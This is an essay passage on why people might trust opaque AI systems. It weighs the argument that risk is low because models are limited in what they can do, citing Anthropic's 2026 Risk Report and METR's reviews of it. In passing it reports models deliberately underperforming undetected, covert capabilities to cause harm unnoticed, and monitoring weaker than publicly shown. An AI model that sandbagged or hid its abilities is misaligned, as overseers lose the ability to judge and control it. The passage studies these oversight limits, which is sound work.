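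Understanding an emulation could be dangerous. Someone who knew how the kind person's brain worked could give the emulation a cortex ten times larger, or replace its ordinary desires with a desire to raise a company's share price. The altered emulation might be much more capable, and people could no longer trust it based on what they knew about the original. An emulation that nobody understood would be harder to corrupt in this way, but it would also be harder to repair, and perhaps impossible to make without a good understanding of the brain.

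### Relying on what a system cannot do

People can also feel safe with a system because it can't do much harm. Nobody needs to know what a chess program is optimizing for if it can only output chess moves. AI developers make a version of this argument for models that can do far more.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers don't want, and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's grounds for confidence are that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, along with its experience with earlier models, its assessments of the current ones, and safeguards such as monitoring. The experience with earlier models is a track record, so its value as evidence depends on how similar the next model is. Anthropic acknowledges that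 relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

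If risk is low because a model can't do much harm, the reassurance lasts only until a more capable model replaces it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company's rating for misalignment has since risen from "very low" to "low". It also says Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in a classifier that screens for dangerous content.

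People also have to establish that an opaque system's abilities are limited. Auditors have already failed to spot models that were deliberately underperforming. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

In November METR reviewed the report's section on AI that automates AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

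Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November work, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers who accept METR's conclusion must rely on both Anthropic's models and METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.
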